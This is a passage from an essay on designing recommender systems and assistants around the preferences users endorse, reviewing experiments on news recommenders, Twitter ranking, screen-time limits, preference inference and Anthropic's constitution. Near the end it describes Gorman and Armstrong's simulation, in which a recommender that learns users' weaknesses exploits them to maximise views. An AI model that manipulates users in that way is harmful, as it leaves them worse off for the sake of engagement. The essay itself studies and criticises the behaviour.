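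The experiment has limits. Each person read one article and gave their opinion immediately, so it isn't clear whether they would have felt better off a week later or kept using a service that sent them finance tips every day. They said what they would pay but didn't pay it. The researchers had also chosen articles with large gaps between the two ratings, so the two recommenders might agree more often on an ordinary feed.

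The wording of the outcome questions may also have favored the ideal-preference articles. Someone who wants to appear serious will say that she would ideally read about pensions, and for the same reason will say afterwards that reading about them was time well spent. This can't explain the whole difference, because people freely admitted to enjoying the ideal-preference articles less, but it may explain part of it.

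A less noticeable problem is that the ideal-preference model captured little about individuals. In the training sample, the articles it picked for each person got an average ideal rating of 68.3, compared with 65.1 if everyone had been given the article with the highest average. For actual preferences, tailoring raised the average rating by about twice as much, from 52.5 to 59.1. Either people's ideals for these ten articles were much alike or the model was poor at telling them apart. Khambatta and colleagues reasonably expect that companies with more data could do better. But much of the benefit here may have come from a shared idea of what is worth reading. A designer who wanted to serve Maya's *own* ideals would need a model that captured more of how they differ from other people's.

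The question about ideals only approximates a question about second-order volitions. Maya might ideally want to read about pensions the way she would ideally like opera: she would be pleased to have the taste but, like Frankfurt's therapist, may not want to act on it. A closer question would name the conflict, such as "You want to watch this and you want to go to bed. Which desire do you want to act on tonight?"

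### What people say they want on Twitter

What people endorse looks less admirable when researchers ask them about individual items on a real feed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. For each tweet, they asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

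People rated the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking very slightly higher than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they rated the ranking's political tweets lower than the political tweets among the most recent ones (by 0.18), and the ranking's political tweets also expressed considerably more anger. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. So engagement was of some use as a guide to what people said they wanted, but it conflicted with their stated preferences most clearly on politics.

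Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated, scoring a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new timeline. This timeline was bound to score well on the users' answers, since it was built from them, but it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking and was less partisan.

But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new timeline also contained less hostility because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. How readers felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the new timeline and Twitter's. In a further variant, Milli and colleagues ranked non-hostile tweets above hostile ones when their scores were tied. This greatly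 reduced hostile content without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, the stated-preference timeline served what its readers endorsed, though people can endorse their nastier desires too. A platform may have excellent reasons to show people civil opponents, but it shouldn't justify this by claiming that people really want it unless they have said so when asked.

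These results were measured at one moment and on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had selected. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 survey. The question also doesn't distinguish between different reasons for the same answer. Maya might say that she doesn't want to see cleaver videos because she finds them dull, or because she finds them hard to stop watching. Only in the second case would her answer express a wish about which of her desires should move her.

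### Why people bind themselves

A commitment device, which restricts a person's own later choices, can be better evidence of a second-order volition than an answer to a question. Suppose that at breakfast Maya sets a limit that will stop her from watching after eleven that night, and that she won't be able to override. If she expected to stop by eleven anyway, the limit would be pointless. If she expected to keep watching and was happy to be moved by the desire to watch, the limit would only get in her way. The limit makes sense if she expects the desire to move her and wants it not to, which is very nearly what it means to have a second-order volition against a desire. Setting it also requires her to give up the option of changing her mind.

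People who set limits on their own behavior don't necessarily endorse the preferences those limits serve. A wanton, who has no second-order volitions, might lock his phone away simply because he wants to be rested. Someone else might set a limit to please a partner. So it also matters how long people keep their limits and what they would give up to keep them.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured both in *Digital Addiction*, which reports the screen-time experiment Brown cites. In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. The participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% could also set daily limits, which took effect the next day. Most of that group set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks.

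Allcott and colleagues also measured how much people valued the limits. They gave participants a list of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for a payment, which started at $20 and fell with each row. A person's price was the amount at which they switched from taking the money to keeping the limits. A few participants, chosen at random, got what they had picked, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly. The average price was $4.20. People who turn down money to keep an obstacle usually want it there.

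A second measure came from a separate offer, which let some participants earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Before the draw, everyone predicted how much they would earn from this bonus and compared the bonus with a fixed payment. A person who is happy with her use should prefer a fixed payment equal to her expected earnings, because she gets the same money without having to cut her use. But 24% of participants said that they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less. People who valued the bonus in this way also tended to value the limits.

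The researchers' model helps to explain who sets limits and who doesn't. Before an evening begins, Maya judges *x* minutes of viewing by its value to her, *u*(*x*). During the evening she chooses as if its value were *u*(*x*) + *γx*, where *γ* is the strength of the temptation. She may misjudge that strength in advance and expect it to be *γ̃*. Leaving habit and prices aside, let *u*(*x*) = *ξx* − ½*kx*², where *ξ* is the appeal of the first minute and *k* is how quickly the appeal falls. (Allcott and colleagues write −*η* for *k*.) Setting the slope to zero in each case gives

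$$
x_{\text{planned}} = \frac{\xi}{k}, \qquad x_{\text{actual}} = \frac{\xi + \gamma}{k}, \qquad x_{\text{predicted}} = \frac{\xi + \tilde{\gamma}}{k}
$$

With the invented values *ξ* = 60, *k* = 1 and *γ* = 30, Maya plans to watch for an hour but watches for ninety minutes. If she foresees the full temptation, she has good reason to set a limit. If she expects a temptation of only 2, she predicts 62 minutes and won't bother to set one. The actual temptation is the same in both cases, but the conflict shows up in her settings only in the first. So a designer can't infer from a missing limit that a user endorses how much she watches.

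On average, the participants predicted their future use fairly accurately. Those with neither the limits nor the bonus underestimated it by about six minutes a day, or 4%. But many people outside an experiment never come across a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) that most large platforms and phones offer limits but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. In the experiment, the surveys guided people through setting a limit that matched the amount of use they had called ideal, and 89% set one. The researchers think the effects would have been smaller without that guidance.

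Once habit is included in the model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the participants' use. The figure is under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a uniform cut would annoy many people and do too little for others. The model defines excess as whatever people wouldn't have chosen in advance. This makes the person's earlier plan the standard, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, but the plan could be the mistake. The participants were also volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and short videos like Maya's have become much more common since.

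The brief also discusses how strict a limit should be. If people can't change a limit, they may come to regret setting it, and some will then stop using limits altogether. A limit they can override with a tap, like Maya's, does little to restrain them. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait should prevent many of the extensions people don't really want while still allowing the ones they do. As of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues were still working with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer on a comparison of these groups.

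A wait might also make overrides more informative. Maya's tap at 11:40 could mean that she has changed her mind or that she has given in to an urge. If she had to wait five minutes and still asked for the swordsmith film, that would be some evidence that she wanted to act on her curiosity. If she forgot what she was waiting for, it probably wasn't important to her. But a persistent craving can also outlast five minutes, so the wait would be better at filtering out brief urges than unwelcome ones.

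### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

Royer (2019), in *Measuring and Addressing Self-Control Problems*, challenges the view that taking up a commitment contract is "smoking gun" evidence that people know they have a self-control problem. The evidence comes from an experiment with 1,248 people at a fitness centre, which Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, report in full. The contracts restricted people's options or penalised them for missing a target, and offered no chance of making money.

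Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more and contracts to go less. Many people signed the contracts for more visits, and they did exercise more. About half of them also accepted a contract for fewer visits. It is hard to think of a settled wish about exercise that would lead someone to sign both. The researchers also estimated how much people's choices in the moment differed from the ones they made in advance, and how much people expected them to differ. Neither estimate was strongly related to who signed.

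Another result is even harder to reconcile with the usual explanation, that people sign contracts because they know they can't rely on themselves. The researchers gave some participants information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, which should have increased demand for the contracts but reduced it. Carrera and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs and noise in how people value such contracts influenced who took them. They estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance, and that paying people a little for each visit would have changed their behaviour as much at a lower cost to society.

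Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why this criticism applies less to their experiment. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for twelve weeks, rather than signing an unfamiliar contract once. Measuring how much people valued the bonus, a method that Carrera and colleagues themselves favour, implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did. And people who used the limits also tended to score higher on a scale of phone addiction and to say they wanted to cut down.

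These replies are convincing about the group, but they help less with one user who set a limit a few weeks ago and overrides it most nights. Maya's limit looks more like a single signature than like twelve weeks of keeping to a rule. A designer could learn more by asking her to confirm it after a month, or by watching whether she tightens, loosens or deletes it when the app makes all three equally easy. The designer could also offer a limit in the other direction, such as a reminder to take an idle hour, because if she accepted whatever the app suggested, her acceptance would be weak evidence of what she endorses.

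Even a sincere commitment can do harm. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues on theoretical grounds that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problems but may hurt those who understand them only in part. Suppose Maya agrees to pay $2 whenever she watches past eleven, believing that $2 will stop her. If it would take $10, she ends up tired and poorer. Her contract is still fair evidence of what she wanted to be moved by, but poor evidence that the contract was a good way to achieve it.

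### Regret the next morning

Regret draws on information that people don't have when they choose. At 11:40, Maya can't know how the video will end or how tired she will be at breakfast. Allcott and colleagues asked people to look back over the past three weeks and say how much they would ideally have changed their phone use. About 42% wanted no change, and about 40% wished they had used their phones at least a fifth less. Both the limits and the bonus brought people's actual use closer to what they called ideal. Khambatta and colleagues' question about time well spent was also backward-looking, but people answered it as soon as they had read the article.

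Regret is an imperfect test, partly because it also responds to luck. If Maya's first meeting is cancelled and she can sleep in, she may not regret the late night, even though she wanted the same things at 11:40. If the swordsmith film is dreadful, she may regret watching it without regretting that she acted out of curiosity. Timing also affects regret, because at breakfast she feels tired and the pleasure is over. A person whose preferences the system has changed, like Bob the believer, may regret nothing.

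The app could reduce the effect of luck on her answer by asking instead, "Knowing only what you knew last night, would you want to act on the same desire again?" It would also have to ask on mornings after she had gone to bed on time, because she may regret missing the film, and a survey only about time spent on the app would not reveal that.

| Signal | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
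| An answer about ideals | Which tastes or choices she thinks well of | She may describe a person she admires, and may not want that ideal to govern tonight |
| An answer about a single item | What she wants to see when she isn't in the middle of watching | It doesn't give her reasons, and she may endorse something one-sided or hostile |
| A conversation about a conflict | Which desire she wants to win, and why | She may not know her reasons, and the questioner may lead her |
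| A limit she sets once | That she expects a desire to move her and wants it not to | She may be confused, or pleasing someone; people who don't foresee the problem set no limit |
| A limit she keeps or pays for | That the wish has lasted and is worth something to her | She may keep it out of habit after her reasons have gone |
| Regret | How the choice looks once she knows the result | It varies with luck, mood and later persuasion, and comes too late for that night |

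Since these signals fail in different ways, a designer can be more confident when several of them agree. If Maya says on a quiet afternoon that she wants her desire for sleep to prevail, keeps a limit for three months and regrets the nights she breaks it, confusion about a settings menu probably doesn't explain the limit. But some errors affect all of the signals. Guilt about late nights left over from childhood could shape her answer in the afternoon, lead her to set the limit and make her miserable the morning after she breaks it, even though she sees nothing wrong with an idle hour when she thinks about it.

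## Representing endorsement in a user model

An app that has collected Maya's answers, limits and morning regrets still needs a rule for using them to estimate what she endorses. The company can't get that rule from the data alone, however much it has.

### Why more data isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out the proof that Franklin and colleagues cite. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into conduct. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. Together the two produce a policy *π*, which is what the person does in each situation:

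$$
p(R) = \pi
$$

An observer sees at most a person's policy *π* and has to infer the planner *p* and the reward function *R* from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given the right planner, because there is always a planner that produces *π* whatever the person wants.

At least four explanations therefore fit Maya's evenings:

- She wants to watch videos and does what she wants.
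- She wants to sleep and gives in to temptation.
- She hates the videos and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing at all, and pressing the override button is just what she does.

The last two are absurd, and the natural reply is that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. By that measure the absurd explanations do well. "She wants nothing" requires little more than a description of her conduct, which every other explanation has to include too. And if one takes a realistic account of Maya and reverses both her wants and the way she acts on them, the result is about as short as the original and gives her exactly the opposite wants. (The measure depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition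 of a reasonable one, so part of this argument is only semi-formal.)

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so another year of viewing data wouldn't help. The policy also includes what Maya says and which limits she sets. If she tells the app that she would rather be asleep, an observer who assumes nothing about her sincerity could explain that statement in many ways.

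Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", which nobody could deduce from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, count some meta-preferences among these assumptions. Their examples are a rule that moral values matter more than tastes, and a wish to be rid of one's unconscious prejudices.

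A second-order volition could serve the same purpose. The designer would assume that when Maya acts on a desire she doesn't want to be moved by, her action is a mistake by her own standard and not a guide to what the app should show her. The designer would also need an assumption about what reveals her volitions, for instance that she usually means what she says on a quiet afternoon. Watson and Arpaly would dispute the first assumption. The designer can check the second only against other signals, which the designer must also trust to some extent.

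### Building temptation into the model

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have filled the gap in several ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume that people go wrong in a few known ways and estimate those errors together with the preferences. Their method has three steps:

1. Imagine a large range of possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how randomly they choose and how steeply they discount the future.
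2. For each of them, calculate how likely the observed choices would be.
3. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the people who would have been likely to make those choices.

The discounting is hyperbolic, meaning a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the steepness of the discounting. Suppose Maya values a late video at 6 and feeling rested the next morning at 10, *k* is 1, and each unit of delay is eight hours. At 7:40 am, the video is two units away and feeling rested is three units away, so they are worth 6/3 = 2 and 10/4 = 2.5 to her, and she plans to sleep. At 11:40 pm, the video is worth 6 and feeling rested is worth 10/2 = 5, so she watches, even though her underlying values are still 6 and 10.

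Evans and colleagues tried the method on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut store and goes in. If random error doesn't explain this, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not much more, or she wouldn't have given in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer way round. (Maya's 11 pm limit is a detour of Beth's kind, and her overrides are like Alice's stop.)

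In one test, someone ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, so the human judges may have been evenly split. In another experiment, with 120 people, judges rated temptation as the best explanation of a single trip after seeing two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. Judges without that background more often thought that the person had a false belief or simply preferred one doughnut store to the other.

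Agreement with human judges is a doubtful test, since observers tend to identify a person's true self with whatever they themselves consider good, and many people think better of a vegetarian café than of a doughnut store. Evans and colleagues themselves say that the field needs other standards. Their model, like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, does not represent second-order volitions. If Maya gladly chose a late Friday, the model might still attribute that choice to her discount rate.

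A successor, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the assumption that a person already acts almost optimally with the assumption that the person gets better over time at getting what they want. It proves that some algorithms can then recover the person's preferences with guarantees, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The new assumption would suit Maya's first weeks with an app better than her four-hundredth late night, when there is little sign that she is improving.

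### A rare signal that designers trust

Another approach starts from one signal whose meaning seems clear and uses it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied it to the notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent to users:

1. Treat whether the user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable.
2. Choose an "anchor", an explicit signal with a known relation to that variable. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.
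3. Draw a network of which behaviours depend on which others. A user has to open a tweet before replying to it, for example.
4. Use the anchor to estimate how strongly each common behaviour indicates value.

An invented example shows how the last step works. Suppose that a company sends 1,000 notifications and assumes that people value half of them. People press the button on 50, which must all be among the 500 they don't value, so they press it on one in ten unvalued notifications. They linger over 400 notifications and press the button on ten of those. If lingering doesn't affect how readily people press the button on unvalued notifications, the ten presses imply that 100 of the 400 were unvalued and the other 300 were valued. The probability that people value a notification they linger over is then 75%.

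If people had instead pressed the button on 45 of the 400, the same calculation would give 450 unvalued notifications out of 400, and a negative probability. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with their simplest model, which assumed that all behaviours were independent of one another once value was fixed. Nearly all of its estimates were negative. A second model avoided most of the impossible numbers but implied that clicking on a notification made it less likely that the user valued it. The researchers then realised that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. Once the model allowed for this, the probability that the user valued a notification rose from a starting point of 0.5 to 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply.

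They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, a far larger test than a grid of restaurants. But they judged the results by whether the relations between the numbers looked sensible, and didn't compare them with what users said they valued. They also had to assume that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone, which can't be quite true.

The choice of anchor determines what the hidden variable means. "See less often" is about the notification, so Maya might press an equivalent button for a video because it bored her. To estimate endorsement, a designer would need an anchor about her attitude to the desire, such as a calm statement that she doesn't want her urge to watch controlling how she spends her evenings. Few users will volunteer such a statement, and the designer couldn't assume that users who endorse late viewing never make one.

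### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, set aside likes and viewing time and look at when people return. They start from the divided user of Kleinberg and colleagues but consider the decision to open the app instead of the decision to stay. Their central assumption is that an enticing session makes a person likelier to return for a short while, and a useful one for longer. The rate at which Maya returns at time *t* is then

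$$
\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \Big[ \alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \Big]
$$

Here *μ* is her background rate of visits, and the sum runs over her past sessions, each at a time *t*′. *α*₁ depends on how moreish she found that session, and *α*₂ on how useful. The effects fade at rates *β*₁ and *β*₂, and *β*₁ is larger. In most of the paper's simulations the rates are 4 and 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the first effect and 37% of the second remain.

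The method describes each video by a list of known features and averages those features over a session. It then looks for the two sets of tastes, one for moreishness and one for utility, that make Maya's actual return times most probable. The recommender ranks videos by the utility set alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two sets, provided that the effects fade at different speeds and that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A working recommender breaks the second condition whenever it chooses tonight's videos based on last night's visit.

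The researchers ran all the tests on artificial data generated from their own model. The method recovered the simulated user's tastes and achieved the highest utility possible in that setting. A recommender that pursued both moreishness and utility achieved little more than half that utility when the two were even slightly opposed. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each. Maya would need more than nine hundred years to supply that many sessions if she opened the app three times a day, although a company could pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests.

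The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with how good the last one was. If Maya opens the app every night out of habit, the method may count this as lasting utility. It could also undervalue a tutorial on cleaning garden shears that taught her so well she never needed another tutorial. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are correlated on average, and they expect their estimates to be right in direction for users as a group. That is plausible, but it wouldn't justify much confidence in the estimate for one user.

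Anwar and colleagues' later method compares what people rate highly with what they choose, and it requires less patience from users. But their test on film ratings was not a fully independent check. MovieLens records ratings and their dates but not which films people could have picked at the time, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They then treated the temptation scores their method produced as the truth when they compared recommenders in the simulation.

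### What to store about a preference

None of these methods produces a finished list of Maya's endorsed preferences, so a user model should keep the evidence as well as the estimate. If an assistant's memory contains only the sentence "Maya likes restoration videos", nobody can tell from it whether she likes them at midnight, whether she is glad to, or whether she still does. A more careful record would give each preference five fields:

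| Preference | Strength | Context | Duration | Evidence of endorsement | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration videos | High | Any evening | Years | Searches for them by name; told the assistant she loves them | 20 September |
| Watching after 11 pm | High | Weeknights | Months | Against: set a limit on 1 September, answered "no" one morning | 2 October |
| An idle hour of videos | Medium | Fridays | Unknown | For: answered "yes" on a Saturday morning | 26 September |
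| Arguing in the comments | Medium | After an irritating clip | Minutes at a time, but recurring | None | Never |

The designer can estimate a preference's strength from engagement, but should never copy that estimate into the endorsement field. Otherwise Maya's most frequent lapses would be recorded as her most endorsed preferences.

Recording the context of a preference stops the app from applying Friday's answer to Tuesday, and it also helps an assistant handle preferences that depend on a situation. Suppose Maya asks for silly clips every evening during a week when her father is in hospital. If the assistant stores a general taste for silly clips, it will keep suggesting them when she would rather watch a documentary. If it deletes the request as a passing mood, it will have no record of what to offer in the next bad week. It should store the preference together with the situation, if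 Maya is happy for it to remember something so personal.

A user model should store duration and endorsement in separate fields because how long a desire lasts doesn't determine whether the person welcomes it. An assistant that sorted preferences only into lasting and situational would store Maya's habit of arguing in the comments as a lasting preference because it keeps coming back, even though she may never have welcomed it.

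The evidence field should list dated events, such as "Set a limit on 1 September", and not just an interpretation of what Maya did, such as "Endorses sleep". A designer who stores only the interpretation can't revise it later or show Maya how the app reached it. The app must also allow the field to stay empty, because it should respond differently to no evidence than to evenly balanced evidence, even though both might lead to an estimate of 0.5.

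### Maya's evening in numbers

An app could combine the evidence with Bayes' rule. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, the designer sets the probability that Maya endorses watching late on weeknights at 0.5. The designer then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if she endorsed it and if she didn't.

| Evidence | Likelihood if she endorses it | Likelihood if she doesn't | Probability that she endorses it, after this evidence |
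|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Long sessions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| She sets a limit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| She answers "no" the next morning | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The first update is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), which is about 0.53. Long sessions hardly change the probability because they are common both among people who are glad to watch and among people who aren't. Setting a limit changes it much more because she is four times as likely to do so if she doesn't endorse late viewing.

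The app's decision should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that withholding the next video when Maya endorses watching it is three times as bad as offering it when she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she endorses late viewing, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from autoplay and 3*p* from stopping it. These are equal at *p* = 0.25, so autoplay should stop when *p* is lower than that.

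After the limit, the probability that she endorses late viewing is 0.22. The expected loss is 0.78 for autoplay and 0.66 for stopping it. These are nearly equal, so the app has good reason to ask her before it changes anything. Suppose she would answer "yes" the next morning with probability 0.8 if she endorses late viewing and 0.3 if she doesn't. A "no" lowers the probability of endorsement to 0.07, and autoplay should stop. A "yes" raises it to 0.43, and autoplay should continue. Averaged over both answers, asking reduces the expected loss from 0.66 to about 0.37. The question is therefore worth asking unless the annoyance it causes her outweighs that reduction of 0.29, a bit under a third of the loss from one wrongly offered video. The case for asking is stronger still because one answer can guide the app for many evenings.

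The calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent given whether Maya endorses late viewing. They probably aren't. If guilt left over from childhood made her set the limit, the same guilt may make her say "no" in the morning. Suppose that among people who have set a limit, the probability of a "no" is 0.5 for those who endorse late viewing and 0.75 for those who don't, instead of 0.2 and 0.7. The final probability that Maya endorses it is then 0.16 instead of 0.07. Autoplay should stop either way, but the assumption can fail badly, as it did in the Twitter model.

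The problem is worse when the same signal recurs. If the app counted every long session as fresh evidence, twelve of them would cancel out Maya's limit, the one clear signal she had given, because 1.125 to the twelfth power is slightly more than four. That would take less than two weeks of ordinary viewing. Five mornings of "no" would have the opposite effect and take the probability below one in a thousand, even if she was merely tired every time. A designer could reduce this effect by treating a run of similar evenings as a single observation.

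The starting probability needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the designer admires Daniel's late-night Portuguese and, for that reason alone, starts Daniel's calculation at 0.8. With the same evidence, his probability is 0.53 after the limit and 0.24 after the "no". The app would interrupt Maya's videos after the first signal but Daniel's lessons only after the second.

The relative weight given to the two errors is also a value judgement, and Maya may not share it. If she thought wrongly offering a video was just as bad as wrongly withholding one, autoplay should stop whenever the probability was below 0.5. She might reasonably want that the night before an early flight. Stopping autoplay is a mild step, since she can still choose another video herself. Wrongly locking her out of the app would do more harm, so the app would need a much lower probability before it did that.

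### Old, divided and missing endorsements

Maya's limit was evidence about her in September. By the following spring she may have a job that starts at noon and no longer need the limit, but the app would still enforce it. A designer might let old evidence fade by gradually moving the probability back towards 0.5. But if the limit counted for half as much after three months (that is, if the app took the square root of the odds), the estimate would rise from 0.22 to 0.35, and autoplay would start again without any input from her. This would benefit a company that earns money from her viewing. It would be fairer for the app to ask her about an old entry and keep the existing setting until she answered.

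Maya's second-order volitions may also conflict, with one favouring sleep and the other an idle hour. An average of the two would satisfy neither. The designer should keep both in the record and have the app ask her whether they apply on different evenings. If they don't, Maya hasn't made up her mind, and the app can't settle the conflict for her by choosing the one with more data.

Some users have never thought about which desire should move them in the evening. The calculation still gives a number for them, because it counts everybody as either endorsing late viewing or not. A designer could add a "no view" option, though long sessions would hardly help to identify it. For these users, the app can go by their ordinary preferences and requests, along with any concern for their health that it openly applies to everyone. Asking them repeatedly may only produce an answer they made up to get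 rid of the question, which the app would then store as something they had always wanted.

### How knowledge of weaknesses can backfire

A record of endorsement can make an app paternalistic even when its estimates are reasonable. If Maya has never asked for help, she may object to an app that withholds a video because it estimates only a 22% chance that she would be glad to watch it. The company could truthfully explain that the estimate came from her own behaviour, but she could reply that the company chose to make that inference and that she had asked for videos. An explicit request should therefore normally outrank an inferred endorsement. The designer can use the estimate to decide what the app does when she hasn't asked for anything, such as whether the next video starts by itself.

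The same information is more dangerous in a system that doesn't aim to serve her. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chooses one video a day from a thousand new ones. Each video has five features that relate to a user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses. If *Δ*<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *Δ*<sub>p</sub> the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

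$$
\Pr(\text{watches to the end}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}, \qquad \text{reward from watching} = 10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2
$$

A reward of zero represents whatever else the user could have been doing, so a video that only moderately fits the user's preferences leaves them worse off than if they had done that instead.

The results are averages over 150 simulated users. A system given both users' preferences and their weaknesses, and designed only to get its videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time and gave users a reward of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got its videos watched about 46% of the time and gave users about +3. Two other systems each started with half of this information. The one given only preferences did the least harm at first, but its users' reward declined as it learned their weaknesses. The one given only weaknesses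 at first exploited them as fully as it could, then did less harm as it learned users' preferences.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and work back to their values. This counts against methods like that of Evans and colleagues, which estimate how steeply a person discounts the future. Gorman and Armstrong's simulation more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that the goal of a company's recommender matters at least as much as the information it has. They stipulated that a video's tricks do nothing for the user, so a system that rewards only completed views was bound to do harm by using them. The system that served users well also had full information but had a different goal.

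The warning still applies to Maya's record. A dated list of her overrides shows when she is easiest to keep watching, and someone in charge of growth could use it to schedule the most compelling videos for 11:40. The company could store the evidence separately and pass the ranking software only an instruction, such as "no autoplay after 11 on weeknights". It could also delete the exact times once it had summarized them. Neither precaution would help much if the company still optimized the ranking software for viewing time, since the software could detect the same weakness from the viewing data.

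### What Maya should be able to change

Milli and colleagues argue that no measure based on behaviour will capture a worthwhile notion of value unless the platform gives users richer ways to respond. Maya should at least be able to read each entry in ordinary language, see the evidence for it, and correct or delete it. If the app has inferred from her limit that she dislikes restoration videos, she should be able to correct this by saying that she loves them and only wants to stop at eleven. Menus are clumsy for such a correction, but research such as *CTRL-Rec* (2025), on controlling recommender systems with natural language, suggests a way for her to make it by typing that sentence.

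She also needs a way to override the limit for one evening without changing the rest of the record. If she wants the two-hour film about swordsmiths, the app should play it without inferring that she has given up her bedtime. It can record the exception and, if exceptions become frequent, prompt her about the limit during the day. She should be able to switch off inferences about endorsement altogether and still have a usable app. Otherwise she might leave them on only to keep the app usable, and the company could mistake that for consent.

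A correction she makes at 11:40 pm is as ambiguous as a tap on the override button. The app can let her watch immediately and ask her to confirm any permanent change the next day. If she has asked in advance for a five-minute wait before overrides, the app should apply it, because she chose the delay as a commitment device. But she should be able to cancel that arrangement in the daytime as easily as she made it. She should also be able to delete information about herself at any hour, whichever of her desires prompted the deletion.

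## How conversational assistants treat endorsed preferences

What an assistant does for Maya at 11:40 depends on what it has stored about her and on how its developer has trained it to treat everyone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish long documents describing the behaviour they want from their assistants, and both documents cover requests that people may later regret.

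### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude new constitution*, the post introducing it, says that explaining the company's reasons should make training more likely to produce good values.

The passage closest to Frankfurt's view is about relying on Claude. In *Claude’s Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, Anthropic says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage them to use it too much when this isn't in their genuine interest. It adds: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want working code without wishing to learn how to write it. But if they have said they want to get better at programming, Claude should take that into account.

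"Would endorse on reflection" is a prediction about a person, whereas a second-order volition is an attitude the person already has. Suppose Maya asks Claude every evening to choose her videos and has never considered whether she is happy with this habit. Frankfurt's test gives no result, because she is a wanton about it. Anthropic's wording may still give one, since she might approve or object if she thought about it. This makes the wording useful for habits that people slip into without noticing. But until Maya reflects, someone else has to guess what she would conclude, and Ahlin's complaint about hypothetical endorsement applies.

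The two standards can also disagree when Maya does have a volition. On the Friday when guilt left over from childhood makes her want her desire for sleep to prevail, she might on reflection endorse the idle hour instead. Here Anthropic's standard is closer to Lewis and Railton's appeal to informed selves than to Frankfurt's, although it requires only reflection, not full knowledge. Claude has less to guess with the programmer who has said that they want to improve, because they have told Claude about an attitude they actually hold.

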